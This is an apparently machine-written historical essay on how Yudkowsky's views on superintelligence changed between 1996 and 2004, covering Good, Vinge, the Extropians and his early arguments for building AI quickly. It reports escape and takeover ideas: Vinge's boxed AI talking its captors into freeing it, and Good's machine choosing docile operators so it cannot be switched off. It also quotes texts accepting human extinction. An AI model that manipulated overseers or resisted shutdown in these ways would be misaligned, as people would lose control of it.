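# How the Singularity Institute's founders went from racing toward superintelligence to fearing it, 1996–2004

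## The people and ideas behind the early push for superintelligence

In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, argued that people should build a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all kinds of thinking) as fast as they could, because it would know what is right and do it. Between 2000 and about 2003 he came to believe that such a mind would by default destroy humanity. In July 2000 he and two others founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so he argued for speed mostly before the Institute existed and changed his mind mostly afterward. Other people had feared such machines long before he took either position.

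### Good's explosion and Vinge's warning

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

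That condition makes human control depend on the machine's cooperation, since the machine has to explain how the control works. Good gave no reason in the passage to expect docility. The explosion isn't guaranteed either, because the series of improvements could slow down if each is harder to find than the last. The definition of the machine doesn't rule this out.

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline Muehlhauser (2012) compiled while running the Institute, quotes Good as writing in 1959 that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 Good explained that nobody should count on switching off the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who had no fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. People would therefore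 have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians.

Arguments for hurrying toward superintelligence, like warnings about its dangers, were in print before Yudkowsky turned ten. In 1982 Good observed that philosophers had not come close to solving their problems in 2,500 years, and suggested building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the answers, including those about ethics. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten our existence, and that we have little choice but to rush toward them anyway because only a fast-growing culture has a chance of surviving the viruses and asteroids that will come sooner or later.

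Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, opened his March 1993 talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by predicting that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended" (Vinge, 1993). He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways to get there: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so, a computer interface so close that its users count as superhuman, or biological improvement of the brain. He called the event the Singularity because existing models of the world would fail beyond it. Yudkowsky and his circle used the word in much the same sense, to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and the unpredictable change that follows.

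Vinge went on to ask whether anyone could stop the thing or contain it, and found no method that he trusted.

- **Banning it.** Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so whoever forbids it only makes sure that someone else gets there first.
- **Locking it up.** Imagine captors who keep you in your house and think a million times slower than you do. Over some years of your own time you would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.
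- **Building in rules**, on the model of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favor the unrestricted one.

Vinge wrote that if all three fail, the physical extinction of the human race is one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest. He had hoped that enhancing human minds would prove clearly safer than building artificial ones. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the *Whole Earth Review* version of the talk, he conceded that it might not, because humans were shaped by millions of years of deadly competition and a creature built from nothing might turn out more benign.

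Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would come next, chiefly the rise of humans over other animals. These give some reason to expect that a superior mind would not be anyone's tool, but very little idea of what it would want. Vinge himself thought the new era too different to fit into "the classical frame of good and evil". A reader could accept his claims about speed and inevitability and still decide for himself what the machine would value, which is roughly what Yudkowsky did.

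### The Extropians

He worked out much of that answer in public, on the email list of the Extropians. They were a branch of transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to take people beyond the limits of human biology. Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, started *Extropy* magazine with Tom Morrow in 1988, in a first edition of 50 copies. They meant the name as the opposite of entropy. The mailing list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-founder of a rival transhumanist association, judged the list perhaps the most important thing the Institute ran. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) recalled that many people in the mid-nineties first met transhumanist views there. He wrote that the quality of the discussions varied greatly, but that the best were in some respects far ahead of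 anything in books or journals.

In July 1996 More posted the group's creed, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), to the list for newer subscribers. It named five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The tone was cheerful and combative. More wrote that Extropians were excited by profound innovation that frightened others, and that they opposed an "apocalyptic environmentalism", which he accused of hallucinating catastrophe. He described the Singularity as something "some of us" expect. He favored "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but in the same sentence rejected any stifling of progress.

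The Extropians' optimism about technology came with a distrust of anyone who might regulate it. More wanted individuals to weigh the risks of new technology for themselves, and rejected central control by "self-proclaimed experts". People inside and outside the movement disagreed about how libertarian this made it. When Bostrom raised the matter on the list in November 1997, More (1997), in a reply on the *History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, insisted that the Principles had never included libertarianism as a defining idea. He was right about the definition, but the 1996 text had presented the free market as the embodiment of spontaneous order and put Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* among its first ten recommended books. "Open society" replaced "spontaneous order" only in version 3.0 of the *Extropian Principles*, which More (1998) presented as compatible with many kinds of social order. Journalists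 noticed the politics. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British *Observer*, introduced the Extropians as libertarians who wanted to privatize the oceans and the air.

The group's politics limited how its members could respond to a technology they thought was dangerous. They could hardly propose that governments restrain it, so their remaining options were to build it first or to build it better.

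Some people around the list also took the replacement of humanity calmly. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec gave the keynote at the first Extropian conference in 1994, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans. This side of the movement troubled Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) quoted Moravec telling an interviewer that what people do doesn't matter, since they will be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel could not reconcile this with More's talk of benevolence, though he added that More and Moravec did not agree on everything.

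Many of the group's practical hopes rested on molecular nanotechnology, the building of objects atom by atom with molecule-sized machines. Eric Drexler had made the case for it in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Coal and diamond are the same atoms in different arrangements, and so, more or less, are diseased and healthy tissue. A machine that could place atoms at will might therefore cure most disease, stop aging, open up space cheaply, and revive people whose bodies had been frozen at death. Bostrom listed these possibilities along with a darker one, the rapid production of vast arsenals. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's non-biological assemblers were impossible, but Bostrom replied that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. People on the mailing list discussed nanotechnology as something that was coming.

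### Yudkowsky and the other founders

Yudkowsky was born on 11 September 1979 and grew up reading the books that Extropians recommended to one another. In 2008 he described his childhood in a series of blog posts later titled "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age" (the 2008 memoir). At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a rebuttal of the 1970s predictions of famine and exhausted resources. In the post *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalled a world clearly divided between scientists and engineers and the people who had opposed vaccination, anesthetics and steam engines. His father used to say that under the present system the authorities would have outlawed the automobile to protect the saddle industry. The young Yudkowsky suspected that anyone who said technology has risks as well as benefits secretly wanted to regulate it.

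Yudkowsky was also convinced that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. He came to this view because his parents would tell him that experience mattered more, for example when he tried to argue with them about Judaism. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, another post in the memoir, he traced his later error partly to this conviction. As far as he could see, his own moral code rested on his intelligence, so he thought a greater intelligence ought to have a better one.

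School played little part in this. Goertzel reported that Yudkowsky developed a lasting lack of energy after the seventh grade, that his parents' attempts to help failed, and that he could work again only when they let him run his own life. Yudkowsky concluded from this that well-meaning people and governments can do a lot of damage to those they don't understand.

At eleven, Yudkowsky had meant to work on nanotechnology. Then he borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library, and on page 47 he read about history reaching a point where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes "beyond our understanding". In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled thinking that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. Vinge had warned of the end of the human era, but Yudkowsky came away wanting to bring it about. The 2008 memoir dates the discovery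 to 1996, when he was sixteen or seventeen, and describes it less dramatically (it was "massively obvious in retrospect"), but the two accounts agree that he vowed to devote his life to the idea.

The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the site Timelines lists the other two founders as Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, who was then named Sabine Stoeckel.

### Four terms

Yudkowsky planned to reach superintelligence through what he called **seed AI**. As Goertzel explained it, someone first writes a moderately intelligent program that can change its own code, and the program then makes itself smarter and smarter. This is the explosion Good described, except that it starts with a program below human level rather than a machine already better than any human at everything. The program reaches superintelligence only if each round of improvement makes it good enough at programming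 to find the next.

A **utility function** is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent seldom knows for certain what will follow from an action, it can weigh each number by the probability of that outcome and add up the results. The total is the action's **expected utility**:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

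A program that routes parcels might score an early delivery 12, an on-time one 10 and a late one 0. The motorway gives a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of arriving late, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A back road gives a 70% chance of arriving early and a 30% chance of arriving late, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, and the program takes the motorway. If the score for an early delivery rises from 12 to 14, the back road's expected utility becomes 9.8 and the program takes that instead, though the roads haven't changed. A smarter program would estimate the probabilities better and might discover a third road, but nothing in the formula would lead it to revise the scores.

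**Moral realism**, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, bears on whether something outside the formula would do so. To conclude from realism that a superintelligence would be safe, one must also believe that a smarter mind would discover the moral truths and act on them, even against the goals its builders gave it, and that those truths are good for humans. Yudkowsky was a realist by the end of 1996, when he told the list, in a reply about *Singularity-worship*, that if human lives have any objective meaning then "the Powers will know that", the Powers being his name for superintelligences. In the same message he said their good behavior depended on whether such a meaning could override built-in goals. He does not seem to have got his realism from the Extropians around him, if Goertzel was right that they regarded morals as products of biology and culture.

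### The surviving record

The better evidence for this history was written at the time. More wrote in July 1996 that messages were just beginning to appear in the list's archive, so the first five years of discussion are mostly unavailable. Yudkowsky's part of the record begins on 18 November 1996, when he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in a post headed *Sites* (Yudkowsky 1996). The post also announced the essay's "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. His later design documents and plans include "Coding a Transhuman AI" (1998), *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001).

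Yudkowsky revised these texts over time, so some surviving copies are hard to date. A reader commenting on a *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no copy of the 1996 essay older than a 2000 update, which links to an institute that did not exist when he first wrote it. *The Plan to Singularity* has a later note marking much of it as obsolete. The list posts are a more reliable guide to what he believed in a given month.

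The other kind of evidence is Yudkowsky's 2008 memoir, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. The LessWrong Wiki's page on it lists eleven posts and dates the events roughly to 2000–2003. In the memoir, Yudkowsky explains motives that the early documents leave out, but he wrote it years after the events, to teach a lesson about his own mistakes.

Yudkowsky wrote nearly all of this material. Brian and Sabine Atkins helped him found an institute to build the superintelligence he described. They may have shared his reasons at every stage or at none, so this report attributes his views to them only where there is evidence that they shared them.

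## 1996–1998: The case for building superintelligence as fast as possible

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced "Staring into the Singularity" on 18 November 1996. It was largely about how little anyone could know. He described it as an attempt to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans and to explain why it is futile to discuss life after the Singularity. Its "Interim Meaning of Life" was nevertheless to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

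Yudkowsky called superintelligence incomprehensible, but he wanted to build it quickly because people don't know what life is for, or whether it is for anything, and a much smarter mind might be able to find out. Until then, he thought, the most useful thing anyone could do was help create such a mind. This instruction was "interim" because it would lapse once the answer was known.

### A goal that justifies itself

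Two weeks later, on 3 December, Yudkowsky explained on the list what he meant by a meaning of life. Most goals serve other goals, he wrote. You cross the room to get a tissue, so that you can blow your nose and stop an itch that evolution made unpleasant. A sensible mind checks these links, because there is no point in crossing the room if a tissue is already at hand. But the chain seems to end in something that evolution or upbringing put there without any justification. Yudkowsky wanted a goal that justified itself and needed no other goal behind it, which he called the Meaning of Life. He compared it to a First Cause, which has no cause itself. Since such a goal would depend on nothing else, he expected it to be the same for every observer.

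If he was right, any mind that questions all its goals will arrive at the idea of such a goal and, if it doesn't yet know what the goal is, will try to find it. He thought this was as true of a superintelligence as of himself.

A correspondent objected that "self-justifying" is an empty word, because justification is a relation between two different things. Yudkowsky answered on 5 December that one could say the same of reference, though some sentences refer to themselves. This is a fair reply to the claim that the word is meaningless, but it doesn't show that any goal is self-justifying. His own example of something self-justifying was the reason why anything exists at all, which is not much easier to identify than a self-justifying goal.

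By February 1997 Yudkowsky admitted that with ethics he had "nothing to point to", whereas with the universe and conscious experience he could at least point to the thing that needed explaining. He therefore spoke of engineering a self-justifying goal rather than discovering one, and thought this would require solving the problems of the First Cause and consciousness. He put the chance of success at between 20% and 70%, depending on how optimistic he felt that day. He added that failure might explain why we hear from no other civilizations, if every one reaches its Singularity, finds no meaning and kills itself.

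Humans seemed unlikely to settle any of this, so a great deal depended on how much smarter a mind could get. In the essay, Yudkowsky had defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent, and what it can comprehend. He imagined a step up in smartness that would make everything inventable obvious and let a mind take in all of human knowledge at once, the way people take in a picture. He admitted that he had thought of this in about thirty seconds. Such a mind might answer questions that philosophers had failed to answer, as I. J. Good had suggested in 1982.

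Max More, the Extropians' founder, was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead straight to anything drastically smarter. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. He answered that a seed AI could make its own code more efficient and so get more intelligence out of the same hardware. He expected its progress to stall below human level, while it didn't yet understand its own architecture, and then to jump sharply past humans. He conceded that More could be right, since humans all have roughly the same intelligence and this might mark some universal sticking point. Even then, he expected the delay to last ten years at most.

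### Ethics as a product of intelligence

Yudkowsky had a separate reason for believing that the resulting mind would behave well. *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008) traces his confidence to an exchange with someone who said that being a good person depends on wisdom, not intelligence, and asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. He recalled taking this for denial, because his own ethics owed so much to his intelligence. To show the connection, he suggested trying to explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. (In that game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.) He concluded that superintelligence should bring "supermorality".

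Yudkowsky put the intuition more carefully in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a statement of what people who work for the Singularity have in common. He revised the text in 2001, so it is imperfect evidence for the 1990s, but this part reads like the older view. He wrote that intelligence is the essence of morality because it is the essence of decision. He argued that anyone who debates ethics uses arguments a Neanderthal could never have followed, and so admits that less capable minds would have got the answer wrong. He counted his own past selves among those minds. He saw no reason to think this pattern stops with present-day humans, and he believed there was at least one equally deep argument that he didn't yet know.

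This argument is partly right. A creature that can't represent another's interests can't take them into account, and people have improved their moral views by thinking. But understanding the Prisoner's Dilemma may give a person a better reason to cooperate or a better way to cheat. The historical argument gives some support to the claim that a smarter mind would know more about ethics. Whether it would act on that knowledge is a separate question, since con artists often understand other people's feelings and still cheat them.

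In 1998 Yudkowsky asked what happens to a mind's goals as it repeatedly rebuilds itself. He argued that the mind can work out a goal again if there are good reasons for it, but that a goal someone simply imposed has to survive every revision, because nothing restores it once it is lost. Moral questions are questions of truth, he wrote, and truths last longer than lies in such a mind. He gave an 85% chance that, at least for any AI humans could design, there is some level of intelligence beyond which reasoned goals are certain to prevail over imposed ones, and he thought it nearly certain that they would do so in any case. He listed the alternative, that a superintelligence might keep essentially arbitrary goals, among unlikely scenarios under "Weird motivations" and rated it "very slightly plausible".

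This argument depends on some goals following from the facts alone, without proving that any do. If none do, there are no reasoned goals to displace the imposed ones. A mind that wants something also has a reason to keep wanting it when it redesigns itself, since a successor that stopped wanting it would produce less of it.

### The bet that couldn't lose

Yudkowsky wanted an argument, rather than just an intuition, that building a superintelligence was right whatever the truth about morality turned out to be. The fullest statement of that argument is in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a post from the 2008 memoir, where he attributes it to a younger self called "Eliezer1997".

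The argument starts from the possibility that life has no meaning. If so, no outcome is better than any other, so this possibility can't affect which choice is best. You can therefore ignore it and act as if life has a meaning, even if you don't know what that meaning is. Since humans are still arguing about it, the problem is probably too hard for them, so they should build a mind that can solve it.

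Some invented numbers illustrate the argument's structure. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning. Building a superintelligence scores +10 if life has a meaning and 0 if it doesn't. Not building one scores 0 either way.

EU(build) = *p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 10*p*

EU(don't build) = *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 0

If the probability *p* that life has a meaning is 0.5, building superintelligence scores 5 and not building it scores 0. If *p* is 0.01, building still scores higher, by 0.1 to 0. The same holds for any *p* above zero, so the argument doesn't require an estimate of *p*.

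Yudkowsky warned in the memoir that he didn't trust his reconstruction, and he asked readers not to make him reread his old writings. His reconstruction mostly matches them. A rough version of the argument appears in his post of February 1997, where he wrote that if everything proves meaningless "we can commit suicide at leisure", but that it would be stupid to do so first and be wrong. He compared this to cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, which he thought worth signing up for even if it had only a 10% chance of working. By 1998, in *Singularity Analysis*, he said outright that the possibility that everything is meaningless cancels out when you decide where to put your efforts.

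The argument also accounts for a remark that otherwise sounds reckless. On 7 September 1998 Yudkowsky told the list that he could weigh the darkest possibilities calmly, because his dedication to the Singularity was "fairly unaffected" by probabilities anywhere between 0% and 90%. The possibilities he had in mind were that life might have no meaning, that human life in particular might have none, and that people might die instead of being upgraded. (With *p* at exactly zero the two choices tie, but he did say "fairly".)

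The cancelling itself is sound, because a case in which all your options score the same can't help you choose between them. Yudkowsky's mistake, which he recognized in 2008, was to think that the meaningless case cancels because its outcomes score zero. He had pictured utility as a kind of stuff that outcomes contain, so that a meaningless world contains none. But only the differences between scores matter. If every outcome in that world were equally precious and scored 100, both sides of the comparison would gain (1 − *p*) × 100 and the difference between them would still be 10*p*.

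The +10 is based on the unsupported assumption that if life has a meaning, building a superintelligence serves it. Most of what later proved wrong with the argument comes from that assumption.

The calculation also gives no reason for speed, because it compares building with never building, and a mind built in fifty years could look for the meaning of life just as well. Yudkowsky needed other premises to justify "as fast as possible." In *The Singularitarian Principles* he pointed out that 150,000 people die every day, and that delay would condemn many of those then alive to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay that way. He also thought somebody would create a superintelligence sooner or later whatever safeguards were in place, so delay would only leave the same choice to other people, and he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology might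 come first. The appeal to his grandparents is moving, but it counts only if human lives matter, which is one of the questions he had left for the superintelligence to answer. Presumably he would have said that the other cases cancel.

### The interim goal system

In 1998 Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the design of an AI. He announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a half-finished document, in *SITE*, a mailing-list post of 7 September (Yudkowsky, 1998). The document described an interim goal system, in which an AI starts without given values and tries to find out what, if anything, is worth doing.

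Nick Bostrom found this hard to credit. In February 1999 Yudkowsky told him that certain lines of logic would produce goals in any system that reasons with probabilities, whatever goals it began with. Bostrom's reply was "What?!?" On 24 February Yudkowsky went through the steps for a program with a blank slate:

1. The program forms a pair of opposite statements. P is "some goal has a value other than zero", and not-P is "every goal has zero value". It gives P an unknown probability, which we can call *u*.
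2. It considers a choice under each statement. Under not-P all the options tie, so only P can separate them. Under P, *u* multiplies every score alike, so it can't change their order.
3. The program can now act as if there is a goal G worth pursuing, though it knows neither what G is nor how much it is worth. Yudkowsky stressed that it acts as if P were true without assuming that it is.
4. Some rules of thumb apply to any goal at all. Thinking about a goal, for instance, usually helps you achieve it. So "think about G" acquires a positive value, and the program has something to do.

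The program's calculation is the same as the teenager's. Suppose it can either study a question or sit idle, and studying would serve G by 3 units more. The difference in expected value is 3*u*, which is positive whether *u* is nine in ten or one in a million, so the program studies.

Two days later, Yudkowsky (1999) briefly mentioned the link between this unknown goal and self-improvement in *Comparative AI disasters*. The design tied the value of G to how much more useful a superintelligence would be than the program's existing intelligence. A smarter mind can better identify and achieve G, whatever it is, so the interim task of an AI that doesn't know its purpose is to become smarter. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky had described how this phase would end. Past some point, the AI would either know what is valuable and act on it, or become certain that nothing is, in which case the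 interim goal system would collapse and the AI would become inactive. He summed up the result of this second ending as "Who cares?" and gave it a "moderate probability."

Yudkowsky was less clear about whether the AI needed an initial goal. On 15 September 1998, replying to a subscriber who thought that an AI without built-in wants would be harmless, he agreed that it wouldn't rebel but said that it wouldn't do anything else either. It had to start with at least one goal, and this had to be an ordinary goal that the AI could reconsider and could have come up with by itself. By February 1999 he was saying that goals appear without any initial goals, and in 2000 he remembered this as having been his point all along. Both versions rely on something the programmer builds in. In the earlier one, the programmer writes down the conclusion of the reasoning because a machine with no goals has no motive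 to reason its way there. In the later one, someone still has to build a machine that picks the option with the highest score, because otherwise proving that studying beats idling by 3*u* wouldn't make it study.

No step in the design mentions human beings, and Yudkowsky opposed programming the AI to care about them. The AI would treat people well only if it discovered that it should.

### The missing case

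Dan Fabulich, another subscriber to the list, found the flaw in step 1. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, posted on 24 March, pointed out that "some goals have value" and "no goals have value" don't cover all the possibilities in the way Yudkowsky's argument needed. A goal might have value for one agent and none for anyone else. Fabulich wrote that his own goals were perfectly real but might be real only for him. Two rational and moral people could then be in direct conflict and both be correct.

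If values belong to particular agents, they don't cancel out. Suppose an AI wants to break Fabulich down for spare parts. The outcome may have positive value for the AI and negative value for Fabulich, and neither is mistaken. Fabulich would then be right to oppose building the AI. He expected the AI to win such a conflict unless he had become some kind of superintelligence himself.

He gave no figures, but we can add his case to the earlier example by giving it probability *q*. If it holds, building scores −100 from the viewpoint of a human who would lose everything he cares about.

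| What is true | Probability | Build | Don't build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Something has value for everyone | *p* = 0.5 | +10 | 0 |
| Values are real but belong to particular agents | *q* = 0.1 | −100 | 0 |
| Nothing has any value | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of building is now 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = −5, so not building is the better choice. With these scores, that is true whenever *q* is more than a tenth of *p*. The figures are only illustrative, because nobody has a principled way to put universal value and one person's concerns on a single scale, and if the loss were smaller than 50, building would come out ahead again. But the objection does show that you can no longer decide without estimating the probabilities and the stakes, and the original argument was attractive because it made those estimates unnecessary.

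Yudkowsky had already dismissed a similar case in February 1997, when other subscribers told him that living and enjoying life were answer enough. He asked why survival should be the meaning of life just because the genes happen to give it a default value of +42, and he refused to let "one arbitrary number" have such power over his life. That attitude explains how he could score a world without objective meaning at zero. People in such a world would still love their children and want to live, but he did not count those desires.

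Yudkowsky replied to Fabulich the same morning, but briefly, because he considered his published account of the interim goal system out of date. He had decided in February that goals are just stored decisions, which an AI would reorganize early on. He wrote that he had "decoupled" the design from objective morality, and that it makes no assumption about whether goals are relative to an observer. In his description, the AI assumes only that one of its options is "most correct", and the reader may add "to the AI".

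This may be an adequate defence of the engineering, since an AI can look for what is most correct to the AI. But it concedes the argument to Fabulich, who wanted to know why he should help build the AI. If what the AI finds is correct only to itself, he has no reason to help.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky recalled how he had answered people who said that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Either they meant that wiping out humanity was the right thing to do, in which case it should happen, or they meant that there was no right thing to do, in which case they had no grounds for objecting to anything. He missed the obvious third possibility, that the superintelligence would wipe out humanity and be wrong to do it. He concluded in 2008 that he had missed it because he had thought of "should" as a pure essence of compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what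 it should do would be bound to do it. He had assumed, without noticing, that whatever compels an arbitrary mind is what people mean by "right".

A program can learn what is valuable without acting on it. One that routes parcels by a fixed table of scores could learn that a parcel holds medicine for a dying child, and could even predict that every human would call it wrong to send that parcel last. But if the table has no entry for any of this, the program will still send the parcel last. This is a harder problem for Yudkowsky's argument than Fabulich's objection, because it arises even if Yudkowsky was right that some things have value for everyone. It casts doubt on the +10 in the top row, which depended on the superintelligence caring about what it found.

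Yudkowsky had also answered the standard philosophical objection that you can't derive an "ought" from facts and logic alone, only from other "oughts". He had said that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since a cause can come only from another cause. But the cases differ, as he had pointed out himself in February 1997. We know that the regress of causes must have some resolution because the universe exists, and he had no comparable evidence for ethics.

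He thought he had proved that the meaningless case wasn't worth considering, so he never saw the need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" rigorously. He had been good at refuting other people, and he believed he would have found the gap if he had treated his own position the same way.

### "We're dead"

At first, Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to save everyone, but that doesn't seem to have been his only reason for wanting one. In a post on 3 December 1996, he assured the list that the Powers would be ethical and that "they won't knock us off". But in the same message he wrote that if human lives have no objective meaning, he didn't care, ethically speaking, whether "we get ground up for spare atoms".

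Less than two years later, Yudkowsky had lost this assurance. On 7 September 1998 he described his earlier belief that he would survive and become a Power as suspiciously close to what he wanted to hear. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart. Even if they didn't feel threatened, efficiency might require it. He said he could accept a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for the entire human race. He argued that humanity was certain to die within a billion years anyway, and asked whether it would be so horrible if it died "giving birth to something greater".

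*Singularity Analysis*, from the same year, is the most detached treatment of the subject. In it, Yudkowsky reduced the fate of humanity to three questions about superintelligences: whether they still need atoms or other resources, whether they consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade humans by force.

| Do they need atoms? | Do they value humans? | What happens to us |
| --- | --- | --- |
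| Yes | No | "We're dead" |
| Yes | Yes | We become superintelligences or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient |
| No | Yes | They upgrade us by force, or let us live in simulated worlds until we grow up |
| No | No | They leave us alone, or give us all the computing capacity we want |

He reported that he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and that they changed from month to month. After full consideration, he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answer and felt no need for one, because he had what he called the interim goal system for humans. He also took back his old slogan that the Powers would be ethical, saying he hadn't known what "ethical" meant, or that the ultimate good might involve rendering humanity down for its atoms.

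Later texts have the same tone. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos, like that of every other species with technology, was "to become or create our successors". In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he hoped for what he called Apotheosis, endless growth for every human being. If superintelligences took people apart instead, he suggested, they might be right and we might be wrong. In that case, if someone enhanced us until we understood the issues, we would by hypothesis agree with them and commit suicide. Even if people knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, he wrote, this "Shiva-Singularity", named for the Hindu god of destruction, might still be a goal that everyone could share. He thought dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age, though he called the Shiva-Singularity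 much less attractive than Apotheosis.

These passages combine a factual belief, that a superintelligence will find out what is right and do it, with a value judgement, that we ought to accept our deaths if doing right requires them. You could hold the factual belief and still refuse to die, on the ground that your life is yours regardless of what is objectively right. You could also be willing in principle to make way for something better, but strongly doubt that a machine would be better.

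Yudkowsky's acceptance of human extinction depended on his belief that a superintelligence would learn what was right. He was willing for humanity to die for something greater, or for the ultimate good. In these texts, he never accepted extinction by a machine that had learned nothing about right and wrong and would use people's atoms for something of no value to anyone. In 1998 he listed arbitrary goals as a possibility, rated them very slightly plausible, and did not discuss them further. That possibility became important once he concluded that his own design would have killed everyone.

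## 1998–1999: Why the first AI design left out human values

The AI in "Coding a Transhuman AI" started without values, and the document told programmers not to add any. The table of contents that Yudkowsky posted on 7 September 1998 included a section called "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". Damien Broderick, a science-fiction writer with a post in English and cultural studies at the University of Melbourne, quoted the directive four days later in *AI Prime Directive* (1998): "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." He thought this instruction "really silly".

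Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics require his fictional robots not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect themselves, in that order of priority. Broderick doubted that anyone had ever taken the laws seriously, least of all Asimov, who used their contradictions for plots. Yudkowsky replied by citing a passage where Asimov said people working in AI sometimes told him the laws would make a good guide. Yudkowsky also heard about the laws all the time, and he expected to have to argue about them with venture capitalists, marketers and managers.

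Yudkowsky called any rule of this kind a coercion. On 14 September he wrote that a rule counted as one if the AI couldn't have thought of it by itself, using pure logic alone. Such a rule, he said, would drive the AI insane, however well it worked for humans. Another subscriber, Michael Lorrey, had suggested telling the AI to pursue its own rational long-term self-interest, reasoning that it would find that harming others was against that interest. Yudkowsky called this "exactly wrong". He wanted no basic rules at all, whether to serve humans, itself or even the truth. The AI would have to guess what to do, as a philosophically honest human does. When Lorrey persisted, Yudkowsky said that he was speaking as a computer programmer and not as a moral philosopher. Lorrey's good intentions frightened him, because he thought moral altruism had done more damage than greed and stupidity.

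The directive allowed some goals that concerned people. Yudkowsky would have let the AI use even Lorrey's goal as a rule of thumb, so long as the AI could reconsider it. He objected to goals that came without reasons and depended on special code to keep them in place. In February 1999 he explained that a programmer protects an arbitrary goal with locked code and an interim goal by explaining it to the AI in greater detail. For example, instead of locking a young AI's goals to keep it from tampering with them, a programmer could tell it that it makes mistakes and that a mistake here could cause unlimited catastrophe. Yudkowsky expected the explanation to keep the AI cautious until it was too intelligent to need the warning.

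Yudkowsky had little evidence that coercions cause insanity, since nobody had built an AI of the kind he described. Broderick had recommended John Sladek's comic novels about robots that escape their restraints. Yudkowsky had read them, and complained that they never suggest the restraints drive the robots insane. The only detailed account he could name of a coercion failing for reasons of cognitive science was another novel, Greg Egan's *Quarantine*.

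### Why imposed goals were supposed to fade

The directive also rested on Yudkowsky's more general argument that imposed goals would not last. If a mind that keeps rewriting itself loses a "logical" goal, he argued, it can work that goal out again, but it has no way to recover an imposed one. The argument appears in the part of *Singularity Analysis* that Yudkowsky described as mostly a summary of "Coding", and he defended the argument on the list for months.

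Yudkowsky's argument starts from the idea that truths survive revision well because so much else depends on them. If the Sun orbited the Earth, he wrote in January 1999, general relativity would also be false and nothing would hold the air down. But a storyteller can swap two gods in a creation myth without changing anything else. Since he thought moral questions were questions of truth, he expected correct goals to have the same kind of support as astronomy, and imposed goals to have no more support than the myth.

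An example with invented numbers shows how much the ability to restore a goal could matter. Suppose each rewrite has a 1% chance of dropping any given goal. An imposed goal then has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The AI is just as likely to drop a logical goal, but if the next version has a 90% chance of working it out again, the AI will have that goal about 99% of the time.

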